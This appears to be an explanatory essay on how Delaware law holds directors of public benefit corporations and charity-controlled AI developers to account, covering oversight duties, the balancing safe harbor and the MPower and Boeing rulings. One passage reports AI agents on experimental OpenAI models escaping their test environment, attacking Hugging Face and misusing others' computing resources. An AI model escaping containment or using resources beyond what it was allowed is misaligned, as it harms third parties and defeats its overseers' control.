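# Director oversight and its enforcement in public benefit corporations and charity-controlled AI developers

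## How companies and charities hold their directors to account

A corporation acts through its board of directors, a small group that appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises everyone below it. Because directors look after money or purposes that are not their own, the law places duties on them and allows only certain people to sue them for a breach. Who can sue depends on the kind of organization.

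Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence have chosen unusual corporate structures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, from the Grunin Center, counts more than 40 states that offer some version of the form. PBC is a legal status, unlike the "B Corp" certificate, which a nonprofit named B Lab awards to organizations that meet its standards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since October 2025 run its business through OpenAI Group, a Delaware PBC controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation.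 A charity here means a nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose and no stockholders.

A corporation's home state sets the duties of its directors, so most of the law that matters for these developers is Delaware's.

### Care, loyalty and good faith

Delaware directors owe two basic duties. One is the duty of care, which concerns how they make decisions. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, explains that directors must inform themselves before making a decision by critically reading the information that is material to it, though they need not read everything. A judge reviewing the decision will consider how long the directors had the papers, what the papers contained and whether anyone sought expert advice. Directors breach the duty only if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness.

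The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests directors pursue. They may not steer the corporation into an unfair deal with themselves or profit from its confidential information. Loyalty also includes good faith, which is the part that matters most for safety. A director who knowingly fails to do the job is disloyal even if they gain nothing from it, and so is one who knowingly has the corporation break the law for profit.

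Courts give directors considerable deference when applying both duties. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors made it with due care and in good faith and most of them had no conflicting interest in it.

Exculpation removes most of the remaining financial risk for careless directors. It is a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* permits it, but not for intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. The provision covers only money damages, so a stockholder can still ask a court for an order. Where the charter contains such a provision, a stockholder who wants a director to pay for a safety failure has to show more than carelessness, and the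 case will usually depend on whether the director acted in good faith.

### The oversight duty

Delaware's oversight duty covers directors who never heard about a danger, or who heard about it and did nothing. Accidents follow from these failures more often than from a board's vote. Lawyers call it the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and they must respond to the warning signs, or "red flags", that reach them. Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that a board can satisfy one part of the duty and still breach the other.

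The best-known example of a board without a reporting system is that of Blue Bell, which sold only ice cream and so depended on food safety to survive. A stockholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety and no process for the full board to discuss it. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who make no attempt at all to set up a reasonable reporting system act in bad faith and so breach their duty of loyalty. In later decisions, courts have asked boards to be more rigorous about risks that are "mission critical" to the business, but they have given no clear test of which risks those are.

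For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a board that never arranged to hear about dangerous experiments. The events behind a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026 show how such a gap might come to light. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes OpenAI's own claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If a developer's directors had set up no way to hear about such an event, they would be in the same position as Blue Bell's directors. The case against them would be much weaker if they had set up a real channel and the news had come through it slowly.

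In the same lawsuit, the attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. Directors would be in breach if they read a report of escaped agents, understood it and knowingly let the tests continue, but probably not if they or their staff missed the signs. California's case does not raise the question of directors' liability, because it names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, rests on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

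Under the most recent authority, a warning sign must be very clear to count as a red flag. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, stockholders sued the board for failing to oversee safety. The case survived an early motion to dismiss, and the directors settled. The settlement included a $237.5 million payment and a new board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and stockholders sued again. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026) dismissed the new case on August 13, 2026, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

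The stockholders had filled ninety-five pages with reports that the board and its committees received over three years, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn disagreed. A red flag must put directors on notice that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and it must resemble what later goes wrong. Some of the reports do look alarming. Boeing workers kept certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly from 2021 to 2023, and management told the directors in 2023 that its remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But management was also retraining staff and looking for the causes. A remedy's poor results do not show that the directors acted in bad faith, since they are liable only if they know they are failing in their duty.

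The safety committee that came out of the first lawsuit met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024, and those meetings helped defeat the second lawsuit. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that welcomed the ruling, concluded that a properly documented, good-faith monitoring system remains a strong defense. A critic might say that, under this duty, boards benefit more reliably from receiving reports than from acting well on them. Plaintiffs are unlikely to win such cases. The judge who decided *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes in its discussion of the Boeing ruling.

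Zurn also relied on the distinction Delaware judges draw between the risk of breaking the law and business risk, meaning the hazards that come with the company's plans. Directors may not choose to break the law, but they have wide freedom over how much business risk to run. The Boeing stockholders complained that the board had approved production targets too aggressive to meet safely. Zurn treated monthly production goals as a business decision and presumed good faith. A court might well view a developer's timetable for releasing AI models in the same way, at least where no statute governs the danger in question. This is uncertain because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 14, 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

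### Who brings the case

When directors harm a corporation by neglecting their duties, the claim belongs to the corporation. But the board normally decides whom the corporation sues, and few boards will sue themselves. A stockholder can instead sue on the corporation's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit (Keller, 2021, *Delaware Clarifies Its Rules Governing Stockholder Derivative Actions*).

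Before bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit on the corporation's behalf, a stockholder must normally ask the board to act. A stockholder who doesn't ask must give detailed facts showing that asking would have been pointless, usually because too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves to judge the request impartially. Many oversight cases end at this stage, before any trial, as the 2026 Boeing case did. Money from a successful derivative suit goes to the corporation, so the $237.5 million from the first Boeing settlement went to Boeing.

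Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. A person badly hurt by a board's neglect may have no standing to sue the directors for breaching their duties, even if that person can sue the company for the injury.

### Three forms compared

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty in all three legal forms discussed here, but the duties' purpose, and who can enforce them, differ from one form to another.

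| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the directors serve** | The corporation and its stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders, while balancing stockholders' money with a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected | The charity's purpose |
| **Who elects them** | Stockholders | Stockholders | Whoever has that right under the charter or bylaws, possibly the directors themselves |
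| **Who can sue them** | The corporation, or a stockholder on its behalf | The same, but a suit over the balancing requires a minimum holding of stock | Typically only a director or the state attorney general |

The PBC column is based on a 2013 statute that no court had applied to directors' duties until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, explains that the court confirmed that PBC directors have a different purpose from directors of an ordinary corporation, whose decisions ultimately aim at value for stockholders. The people meant to benefit when a PBC's directors balance competing interests get no vote and no legal claim as a result. For charities, the short list of possible plaintiffs comes from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter written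 before OpenAI's restructuring. A charity has no stockholders to bring a derivative suit, so if its own directors don't sue, generally only the state attorney general can.

Anthropic fits the middle column, with some differences. Its stated public benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its shares were trading publicly by November 20, 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects most of the board through special stock, and ordinary stockholders do not. The founders also hold a special share, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing them, together with employees, to overrule the trust.

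OpenAI includes both a charity and a public benefit corporation (PBC). The directors of the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, serve a charitable purpose and answer mainly to attorneys general. The directors of OpenAI Group, the business beneath it, have the duties of PBC directors and answer to stockholders, the most powerful of which is the Foundation.

Hugging Face's position after July 2026 shows a gap in both arrangements. It may be able to sue OpenAI for any damage the attack caused, but it cannot ask a court to find that OpenAI Group's directors neglected their oversight duty, because they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders. The public benefit does not give Hugging Face that right either, because section 365(b) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter provides that a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in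 the benefit or is affected by the corporation's conduct.

Stockholders can sue, and sometimes do when an accident costs the company enough money, as Boeing's stockholders did twice. But they may have less reason to sue when the public bears the risk and the company keeps the profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes this point about Anthropic's trustees. Certain stockholders can sue the trustees, but presumably won't do so over strategies that are unsafe but profitable. The same doubt applies to suits against directors. A safety mission is meant mostly to benefit people outside the company, most of whom own no stock and have no standing to enforce it.

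## The duty to balance profit, public benefit and affected people

The directors of a PBC must consider the interests of people outside the company, even though those people cannot enforce its mission. This obligation comes from a few sentences of the Delaware Code, which leave directors to decide how to meet it.

### The wording of the statute

Under section 362(a), a PBC's purposes include producing a public benefit and operating "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, must name at least one specific benefit. Section 362(b) defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, educational, medical, scientific or technological, among other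 kinds. This definition covers almost any worthwhile aim, including preventing harm and much more modest goals, and the benefit need not be measurable.

Companies write their own public benefit statements and can revise them. Anthropic's stated aim in its 2021 certificate was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who found copies of the company's filings. The stated aim is now "the long-term benefit of humanity". The newer wording gives directors a slightly better argument for accepting a short-term setback, such as a delayed product.

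Section 365(a) contains the balancing requirement. The board must run the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests, meaning their money;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute does not define who is "materially affected". For an AI developer, the group could include employees, users, people whose jobs its products replace, and companies such as Hugging Face. Their interests can conflict with the public benefit as well as with profit. A hospital that relies on a model may want the next version soon, while delaying it may be better for humanity in the long term. Directors would therefore have competing interests to balance even if the company had no stockholders.

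The statute does not define "balances" either. Section 365(a) does not rank the three interests, give them weights or set a minimum for any of them, and it does not require directors to record how they compared them. Two boards could look at the same facts, make opposite decisions and both comply. Because the section is mandatory, directors who refused to consider the public benefit at all would breach it, but directors who considered it and gave it little weight probably would not.

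Section 365(b) begins with the rule from the Hugging Face example, that directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. The rule excludes only duties that would arise from the PBC provisions, so it does not affect duties under other laws, such as those on personal injury.

The rest of section 365(b) is the PBC safe harbor, which protects a director's decision about the balance if the director is informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A director who meets these conditions has, by law, satisfied their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The last condition is very lenient because it requires only that some sensible person could approve the decision, even if most would not. However, the safe harbor applies to decisions, and a board that never heard about a danger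 may not have made one.

### The first court decision

On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook applied section 365 to directors for the first time in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a case about student loans. The case ended before trial, so the facts come from the stockholders' complaint, which Cook had to assume was true.

MPower Financing, a PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. An attempt to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, owned 25.5% of the common stock and held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new money in exchange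 for the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each. The conversion price later rose to $2.25, about a seventh of the $15.50 share price in a 2021 funding round. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the stock and cut the other stockholders' share to about 15%.

The board referred the matter to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a stockholder vote, but a director chosen by Tilden Park objected. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with less dilution. Other bidders had nine days in March to study the company's documents and propose terms. Gordian turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million themselves. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board objecting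 to the deal and asking for a vote. On March 28 the committee approved the deal without a stockholder vote. By then the new loan had grown to about $28 million, and the funds had obtained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers and changes in management.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued in August 2025. They claimed that the committee members had breached their fiduciary duties and that the two funds had aided and abetted the breach. They also asked for an injunction, but dropped that request at the hearing in April 2026. Their complaint was that a more thorough search would have found a better financial deal, and they did not allege that anyone had neglected MPower's students.

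### Price and the public benefit

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to get the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* rule, after a 1986 case. MPower's deal gave control to the two funds, and neither side seems to have disputed that the rule would have applied if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

Cook separated what directors must aim for from how closely a court reviews their work afterwards, two questions that earlier decisions had often confused. Cook concluded that *Revlon* does not determine what a PBC's board must aim for, because directors cannot pursue price alone when the law requires them to weigh it against two other interests. Cook cited a 2014 article in which Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, pointed out that the rule for ordinary corporations prevents a board from favoring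 the bidder likely to be the most responsible owner.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer that is a PBC could sell itself to a lower bidder with better safety practices. No court has ruled on such a sale. The safe harbor would have ended the MPower case regardless of *Revlon*, so another judge might give this part of the opinion less weight.

Cook left open how closely courts should examine such a sale. For a sale of control, judges replace the business judgment rule with a stricter test called enhanced scrutiny, and ask whether the directors' goal and methods were reasonable. Cook thought that a version of this test might suit PBCs, because a change of control matters as much in a PBC as in any other company. Under this version, which Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balance of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. No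 judge has yet applied it. Cook added that MPower's committee would almost certainly have passed the test.

### How the safe harbor ended the case

The stockholders conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that the committee had not been grossly negligent. If the stricter test applied, they could still argue that the committee's efforts had been unreasonable. Cook did not decide whether that test applied, because the complaint failed either way. PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, and the stockholders had criticized only the search for a better price.

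That reasoning could make it harder for a stockholder to win a suit over safety. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege facts suggesting that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Under a literal reading, a board that ignored the safety evidence might escape liability because it had studied the finances carefully. Simmerman and colleagues similarly note that the MPower stockholders did not challenge the totality of the committee's balancing obligations. Cook did not need to decide whether complete ignorance of one interest would be enough to support a claim, and a court might well say that it is.

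In their written arguments, the stockholders made the broader claim that the committee had done no balancing at all, since nothing in the record showed any. Cook rejected this claim because it was not in the complaint and the stockholders had no facts to support it. The committee did not have to prove that it had done any balancing. The stockholders could have used their right to inspect the company's records before suing, but had not.

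Cook wrote that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the competing interests might conceivably be acting in bad faith, although section 365(c) may block even such a claim when they have no conflict of interest.

Cook read the final condition, about ordinary, sound judgment, as a version of Delaware's existing test for corporate waste. A decision is waste only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower got cash it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste, however harsh its terms. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the stockholders cannot file the same claims again. MPower's exculpation provision and another Delaware statute, which protects certain deals that disinterested directors approve, would almost certainly have led to the same result.

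The claim that the two funds aided a breach failed too, because there was no breach. Cook explained in a footnote that the PBC safe harbor gives people accused of aiding directors more protection than exculpation does. Exculpation only spares directors from paying damages, so people who aided their breach may still be liable. When the safe harbor applies, the directors have not breached their duties, so nobody can be liable for aiding a breach. An investor who pressed an AI developer's board to release a model early would be protected in the same way, as long as the board's decision met the three conditions.

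Simmerman and colleagues, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, infer that PBC boards should enjoy "significant protection and flexibility" if they are informed and disinterested and have a rational purpose. They are probably right, but the case was easy. The stockholders conceded most of the important points and never alleged waste. Cook did not have to consider a board that had read strong evidence of danger to the public and gone ahead anyway.

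### Anthropic's delay, decided both ways

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model shows how much the safe harbor permits. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

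*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei may extend the delay if the company has not made enough progress by January.

Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, and "we" could mean the directors or only the managers. The safe harbor protects directors' decisions, so suppose the board approved the delay. Suppose also that a stockholder with enough shares to sue complains about the lost revenue.

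The directors would be informed if they had read about the state of the company's security, the model's alignment and the likely commercial cost. They would probably also be disinterested. Directors who own Anthropic stock would share the loss with the other stockholders, and owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. It would be harder to argue that a director with a large stake in a competitor was disinterested.

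The delay is clearly not waste, because Anthropic gets better security and more time for alignment work in return. Stockholders may not have lost money either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports, citing Reuters, that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, well above the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since Amodei announced several other measures at the same time, but the rise would not help the stockholder's case.

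A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing" and whether Anthropic would have had a gap between large training runs without it. If there would have been a gap anyway, the delay cost stockholders less and the directors would be even safer from a lawsuit.

Now suppose that the board had read the same papers and refused to delay. Lifland (2026), the author of *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But Lifland's modeling suggests that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Directors with a similar estimate could say that delaying would give up much of the company's lead for very little.

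That argument is weaker than it looks, because Lifland estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, whereas Amodei wanted better security and alignment in place when training began. Security and alignment could both improve a good deal in six weeks. A court applying the safe harbor would not have to settle the question, because it would ask only whether a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision.

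The board could also appeal to the mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has more influence over other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI. He still concludes that the industry should slow down. Directors could accept both premises and conclude that starting on time was better for humanity. They could point to two groups of materially affected people, patients who might benefit from faster medical research and the business customers who, as Rojas notes, plan around predictable release schedules. The company would also get an obvious return for its risk, an earlier product.

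Both boards would very probably win. A judge would not ask which had made the better decision. The refusal would be vulnerable if the directors had never looked at the security papers, or if some of them were due a personal bonus when the model came out.

Cook's use of the waste test may slightly favor the refusal. Waste depends on what the corporation gets in return, and a profitable decision always brings in something, even if it does great harm to the public benefit. The return on a decision to give up money for safety is harder to measure. An extreme decision of that kind, such as shelving a finished model forever without giving a reason, might fail the test. Cook was considering a loan and had no need to address this. A judge in a safety case could return to the statute's words and ask whether any person of sound judgment would have exposed the public to that danger.

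The directors of an ordinary corporation could probably have delayed the training run too, by arguing that a stolen or badly behaved model would cost stockholders more in the end. As Cook explained, they may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders. Anthropic's directors can instead admit that the delay will cost stockholders money and say that the public's interest mattered more. Investors had notice of this before the shares went on sale, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic has to balance stockholders' interests against its mission.

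### When a charity's business becomes a PBC

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that the same discretion works badly at OpenAI. According to the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), posted on LexBlog, Delaware wrote its statute for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose to their pursuit of profit. Their directors started with a duty to stockholders, and the safe harbor protects them when they put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the PBC form to make the pursuit of profit legitimate, so the safe harbor now protects its directors when they put profit ahead of the mission.

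If an ordinary clothing corporation pays its suppliers more than it has to, it needs to explain how the extra cost will eventually help its stockholders. Once it becomes a PBC, the suppliers' welfare is reason enough. A charity's AI business might want to sell a product that earns a lot but does little for humanity. If the mission comes first, the directors need to explain how the product will serve it. Once the business becomes a PBC, they can count stockholders' profit as a reason in its own right. The campaign Not For Private Gain made a similar objection to OpenAI's plans in 2025, warning that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission first.

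Goldblatt finds two further problems. First, exculpation protects directors from liability for the decisions that most need policing in a mission-controlled company. This problem is limited, because a court can still order a board to change course. Second, there is no benchmark for judging whether directors have properly balanced a vague public mission against profit. This is harder to answer, because in the Anthropic example the board that delayed and the board that refused could both say, with some justification, that they were acting for humanity's long-term benefit.

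Goldblatt's objection is weaker for decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that OpenAI Group's directors will consider only the mission when making those decisions. The objection applies more fully to OpenAI Group's other decisions, such as what to charge and which products to build.

Goldblatt doubts that even a stricter statute would address the greatest risks. Commercial pressure can build up for years without forcing a formal decision, and a government can make demands that no company can resist. Goldblatt cites a confrontation in February 2026 in which Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense's demands at great commercial risk. OpenAI, which had a more elaborate structure for protecting its mission, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader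 rather than the company's legal form.

One episode involving two companies is not much evidence for that conclusion. Legal form may have helped in a way the comparison does not show, because even a determined chief executive needs a board that can lawfully support an expensive choice.

### Whether a stricter test would help

Without wide discretion, a board might be unable to pay for safety at all. If directors had to put stockholders first, they would need to show that every delay or canceled release would eventually pay for itself, and some of the most valuable precautions never will. Giving courts more power to review the balance might not protect the mission, because only stockholders could ask for that review, and most stockholders who sue are likely to be unhappy about money, as MPower's were. If Delaware judges could reject a balance as unreasonable, an investor might well ask them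 to overturn Anthropic's delay before anyone asked them to stop a dangerous release.

In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter worry that directors have too much freedom to sacrifice profit. They point out that OpenAI Group's directors must ignore investors on safety and security and may put the mission ahead of profit on everything else. They also recall that an earlier intervention by the guardians of OpenAI's mission nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe. Their concern for investors and Goldblatt's concern for the mission can both be reasonable, because directors could use their discretion to favor either.

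A board needs freedom to give up profit for safety, but not the reverse. OpenAI's promise about safety decisions allows directors to spend stockholders' money on precautions but forbids them to count stockholders' profit as a reason for skipping one. Section 365 does not require a PBC to adopt such a rule. OpenAI Group has one because the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained it before they allowed the restructuring to go ahead.

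## The duty to monitor inside a public benefit corporation

A rule about how directors weigh safety, like the one at OpenAI Group, helps only when a safety question reaches the board. The oversight duty is meant to get such questions there. Judges developed that duty for ordinary corporations, and PBC status could strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

No court has ruled on the duty to monitor inside a public benefit corporation (PBC). Nobody alleged a failure to monitor in the MPower case, which Simmerman and colleagues identify as the first on PBC directors' duties. In *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations No Duty to Maximize Value*, the law firm Weil calls the case law scarce and counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to, so few public stockholders have had the chance to sue. The scholarship is thin too. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016),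 by Alexander, who helped draft the statute, includes a chapter on how courts will review PBC directors. It has headings for ordinary business decisions, conflicts of interest, takeovers and stockholder votes, but none for oversight.

The remaining sources, the wording of the statute and the cases about ordinary corporations, suggest that PBC status leaves the oversight duty intact and makes it a little easier to argue that safety is a risk the board must monitor. They also suggest that directors will rarely pay damages if a court treats their failure only as a failure to balance competing interests.

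### What the statute leaves in place

Under section 361 of the Delaware Code, a PBC remains subject to all of the state's General Corporation Law, except where the PBC rules impose "additional or different requirements". This does not quite settle whether the oversight duty applies to PBC directors, because judges derived that duty from the duty of loyalty and it is not written in that law. But the wording of the PBC safe harbor implies that the judge-made duties continue. It describes when a director has satisfied "such director's fiduciary duties to stockholders and the corporation", which would be meaningless if those duties had lapsed. In the MPower case, Cook also assumed that the duties continue, using ordinary decisions on the duty of care to work out what an "informed" director must know.

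None of the PBC rules mentions monitoring. The closest is section 365(a), which requires the board to "manage or direct" the business in a way that balances the three interests. Directing a business includes keeping track of it, so a stockholder could argue that the balancing requirement contains its own duty to monitor, including for harm the company does to outsiders. That duty would be an "additional" requirement in the sense of section 361, but a weak one, because section 365(c) largely removes the threat of damages for breaching it.

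### When there is no decision to protect

The safe harbor applies "with respect to a decision". A board that has never discussed a danger has made no decision about it, let alone an informed one. If Blue Bell had been a PBC, its directors could not have used the safe harbor to defend having no system to keep the board informed about food safety.

Boards do make some decisions about monitoring. Suppose a developer's safety staff propose monthly reports on dangerous tests, and the directors, after reading about the costs and risks, choose quarterly reports instead. They have weighed staff time against public safety, and the safe harbor would almost certainly protect that balancing decision. Ordinary law would protect it too, because courts leave the design of a reporting system to the board.

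The result is harder to predict for directors who consider the matter and choose to receive no reports, perhaps because a lawyer has warned them that the reports would become evidence in later lawsuits. They have made a decision, and they may have no personal stake in it. The decision may not be waste in Cook's sense, because it lowers the company's risk of losing those lawsuits. Section 365(b) also does not require good faith, unlike section 144, another Delaware safe harbor that Cook compared with it. Read literally, section 365(b) might therefore protect these directors.

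A court would probably find a way to avoid that result. Cook quoted Leo Strine's description of the safe harbor as protecting a board's "good faith balancing", and directors who choose not to know about a danger have a weak claim to good faith. They have also arguably failed to inform themselves about the people that danger threatens. But no judge has yet had to decide whether to read the safe harbor literally.

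The distinction affects how a stockholder should frame a case. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies the mechanisms by which it improves itself. It argues that a company building such a system without adequate monitoring has made "a rational economic decision to forgo a costly function". That makes the failure deliberate, which helps to prove bad faith. But the argument could backfire against a PBC, because the more the failure looks like a considered choice about cost, the more easily the directors can present it as a decision that the safe harbor protects. A stockholder would do better to show that managers made the choice and that the board had set up no way to hear about it.

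### Section 365(c) and disloyalty

An exculpation provision cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty. Section 145 generally permits indemnification, which is a company's payment of its directors' legal costs and losses, only for directors who acted in good faith. Under section 365(c), if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to satisfy the balancing requirement is neither bad faith nor a breach of loyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides".

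Without section 365(c), directors who never tried to do the balancing that section 365(a) requires would be in some danger of paying damages, as Cook recognized. Section 365(c) treats their failure like carelessness, so if the charter has an exculpation provision, they pay no damages, and the company may be able to cover their legal bills. They have still breached section 365(a), and a court could order them to do the balancing.

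The statute does not specify whether the conflicts of interest that count are only those of the directors who made the decision or those of the whole board. Cook noted the ambiguity in a footnote but did not resolve it, because MPower's directors had not relied on section 365(c). It could matter more for monitoring than it did for MPower's loan. A board can delegate a decision about a loan to a committee of disinterested directors, but every director shares responsibility for having a reporting system. If the whole board counts, all the other directors might lose their protection because one director's pay depended on release dates.

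Cook added that directors are not conflicted merely because a party to a deal chose them. That may help OpenAI Group's directors, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them (Fried and Reiter, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). All of this is provisional, because Cook's remarks on section 365(c) were not part of the ruling and the section's interaction with directors' other protections remains an open question (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*).

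Section 365(c) covers only a failure to satisfy "that balancing requirement", which is not the source of the oversight duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court described a duty to monitor a corporation's "operational viability, legal compliance, and financial performance". Directors owe that duty whether or not their company has a public benefit. If PBC directors knowingly leave themselves with no means of learning about lawbreaking in the company's main business, they have failed the corporation and its stockholders, and section 365(c) does not excuse them. A knowing failure to monitor can therefore still be disloyal, and exculpation would not cover it.

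The directors would reply that the stockholder had relabeled a balancing claim as a monitoring claim. Deciding how closely to monitor always partly involves weighing cost against safety, and a judge might accept the reply if the complaint mainly alleged harm to the public and little harm to the company. But if every monitoring failure were a balancing failure, the directors of a PBC that made ice cream could ignore food safety with less fear of damages than Blue Bell's directors had. That would be an odd result for a statute meant to extend directors' duties "beyond stockholders", as Alexander puts it.

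PBC status does not make bad faith easier to prove. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, explains that bad faith is the standard for every kind of oversight claim, so these cases usually depend on what a court can infer about the directors' state of mind from circumstantial evidence. The stockholder still has to find the minutes, emails or gaps in board agendas that support the inference.

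McDonnell (2014), in *Committing To Doing Good and Doing Well*, compared several states' benefit corporation statutes and expected a modest "flattening" of directors' risk of personal liability, with the risk falling where it is highest in ordinary corporations and rising where it is lowest. Cook's ruling fits the first half of the prediction, since it relaxed the strict rule for sales of control. The predicted rise might appear in oversight claims, which are hard to win against directors of ordinary corporations, but no case has yet shown it.

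### What a charter could add

The closing words of section 365(c) allow a company to give up the protection. Its charter could provide that a knowing failure to consider the safety of outsiders counts as bad faith, and exculpation would then not cover it. Glover and Korn advise PBCs to check whether their charters have changed the default.

A more precise charter could require the board to receive a quarterly report on failed safety tests and to record its response. Directors who skipped the report would have broken a plain rule in the charter, and they could hardly describe that as balancing interests.

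Directors may refuse to serve under stricter provisions if they could lose their savings over a vague duty. McDonnell wrote in 2014 that statutes that are too strong could scare off investors and managers, while weak ones could let managers "proclaim their virtue while ignoring their duties", but thought then that legislators had got the balance right. *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (McDonnell, 2026), a review of a book by Michael Dorff, is less positive, drawing from the book the point that benefit corporations do less than they might to encourage better behavior. A narrow reporting rule would avoid much of the difficulty with stricter provisions, because a director can comply with it by reading a report, whereas nobody can be sure of having balanced humanity's interests correctly.

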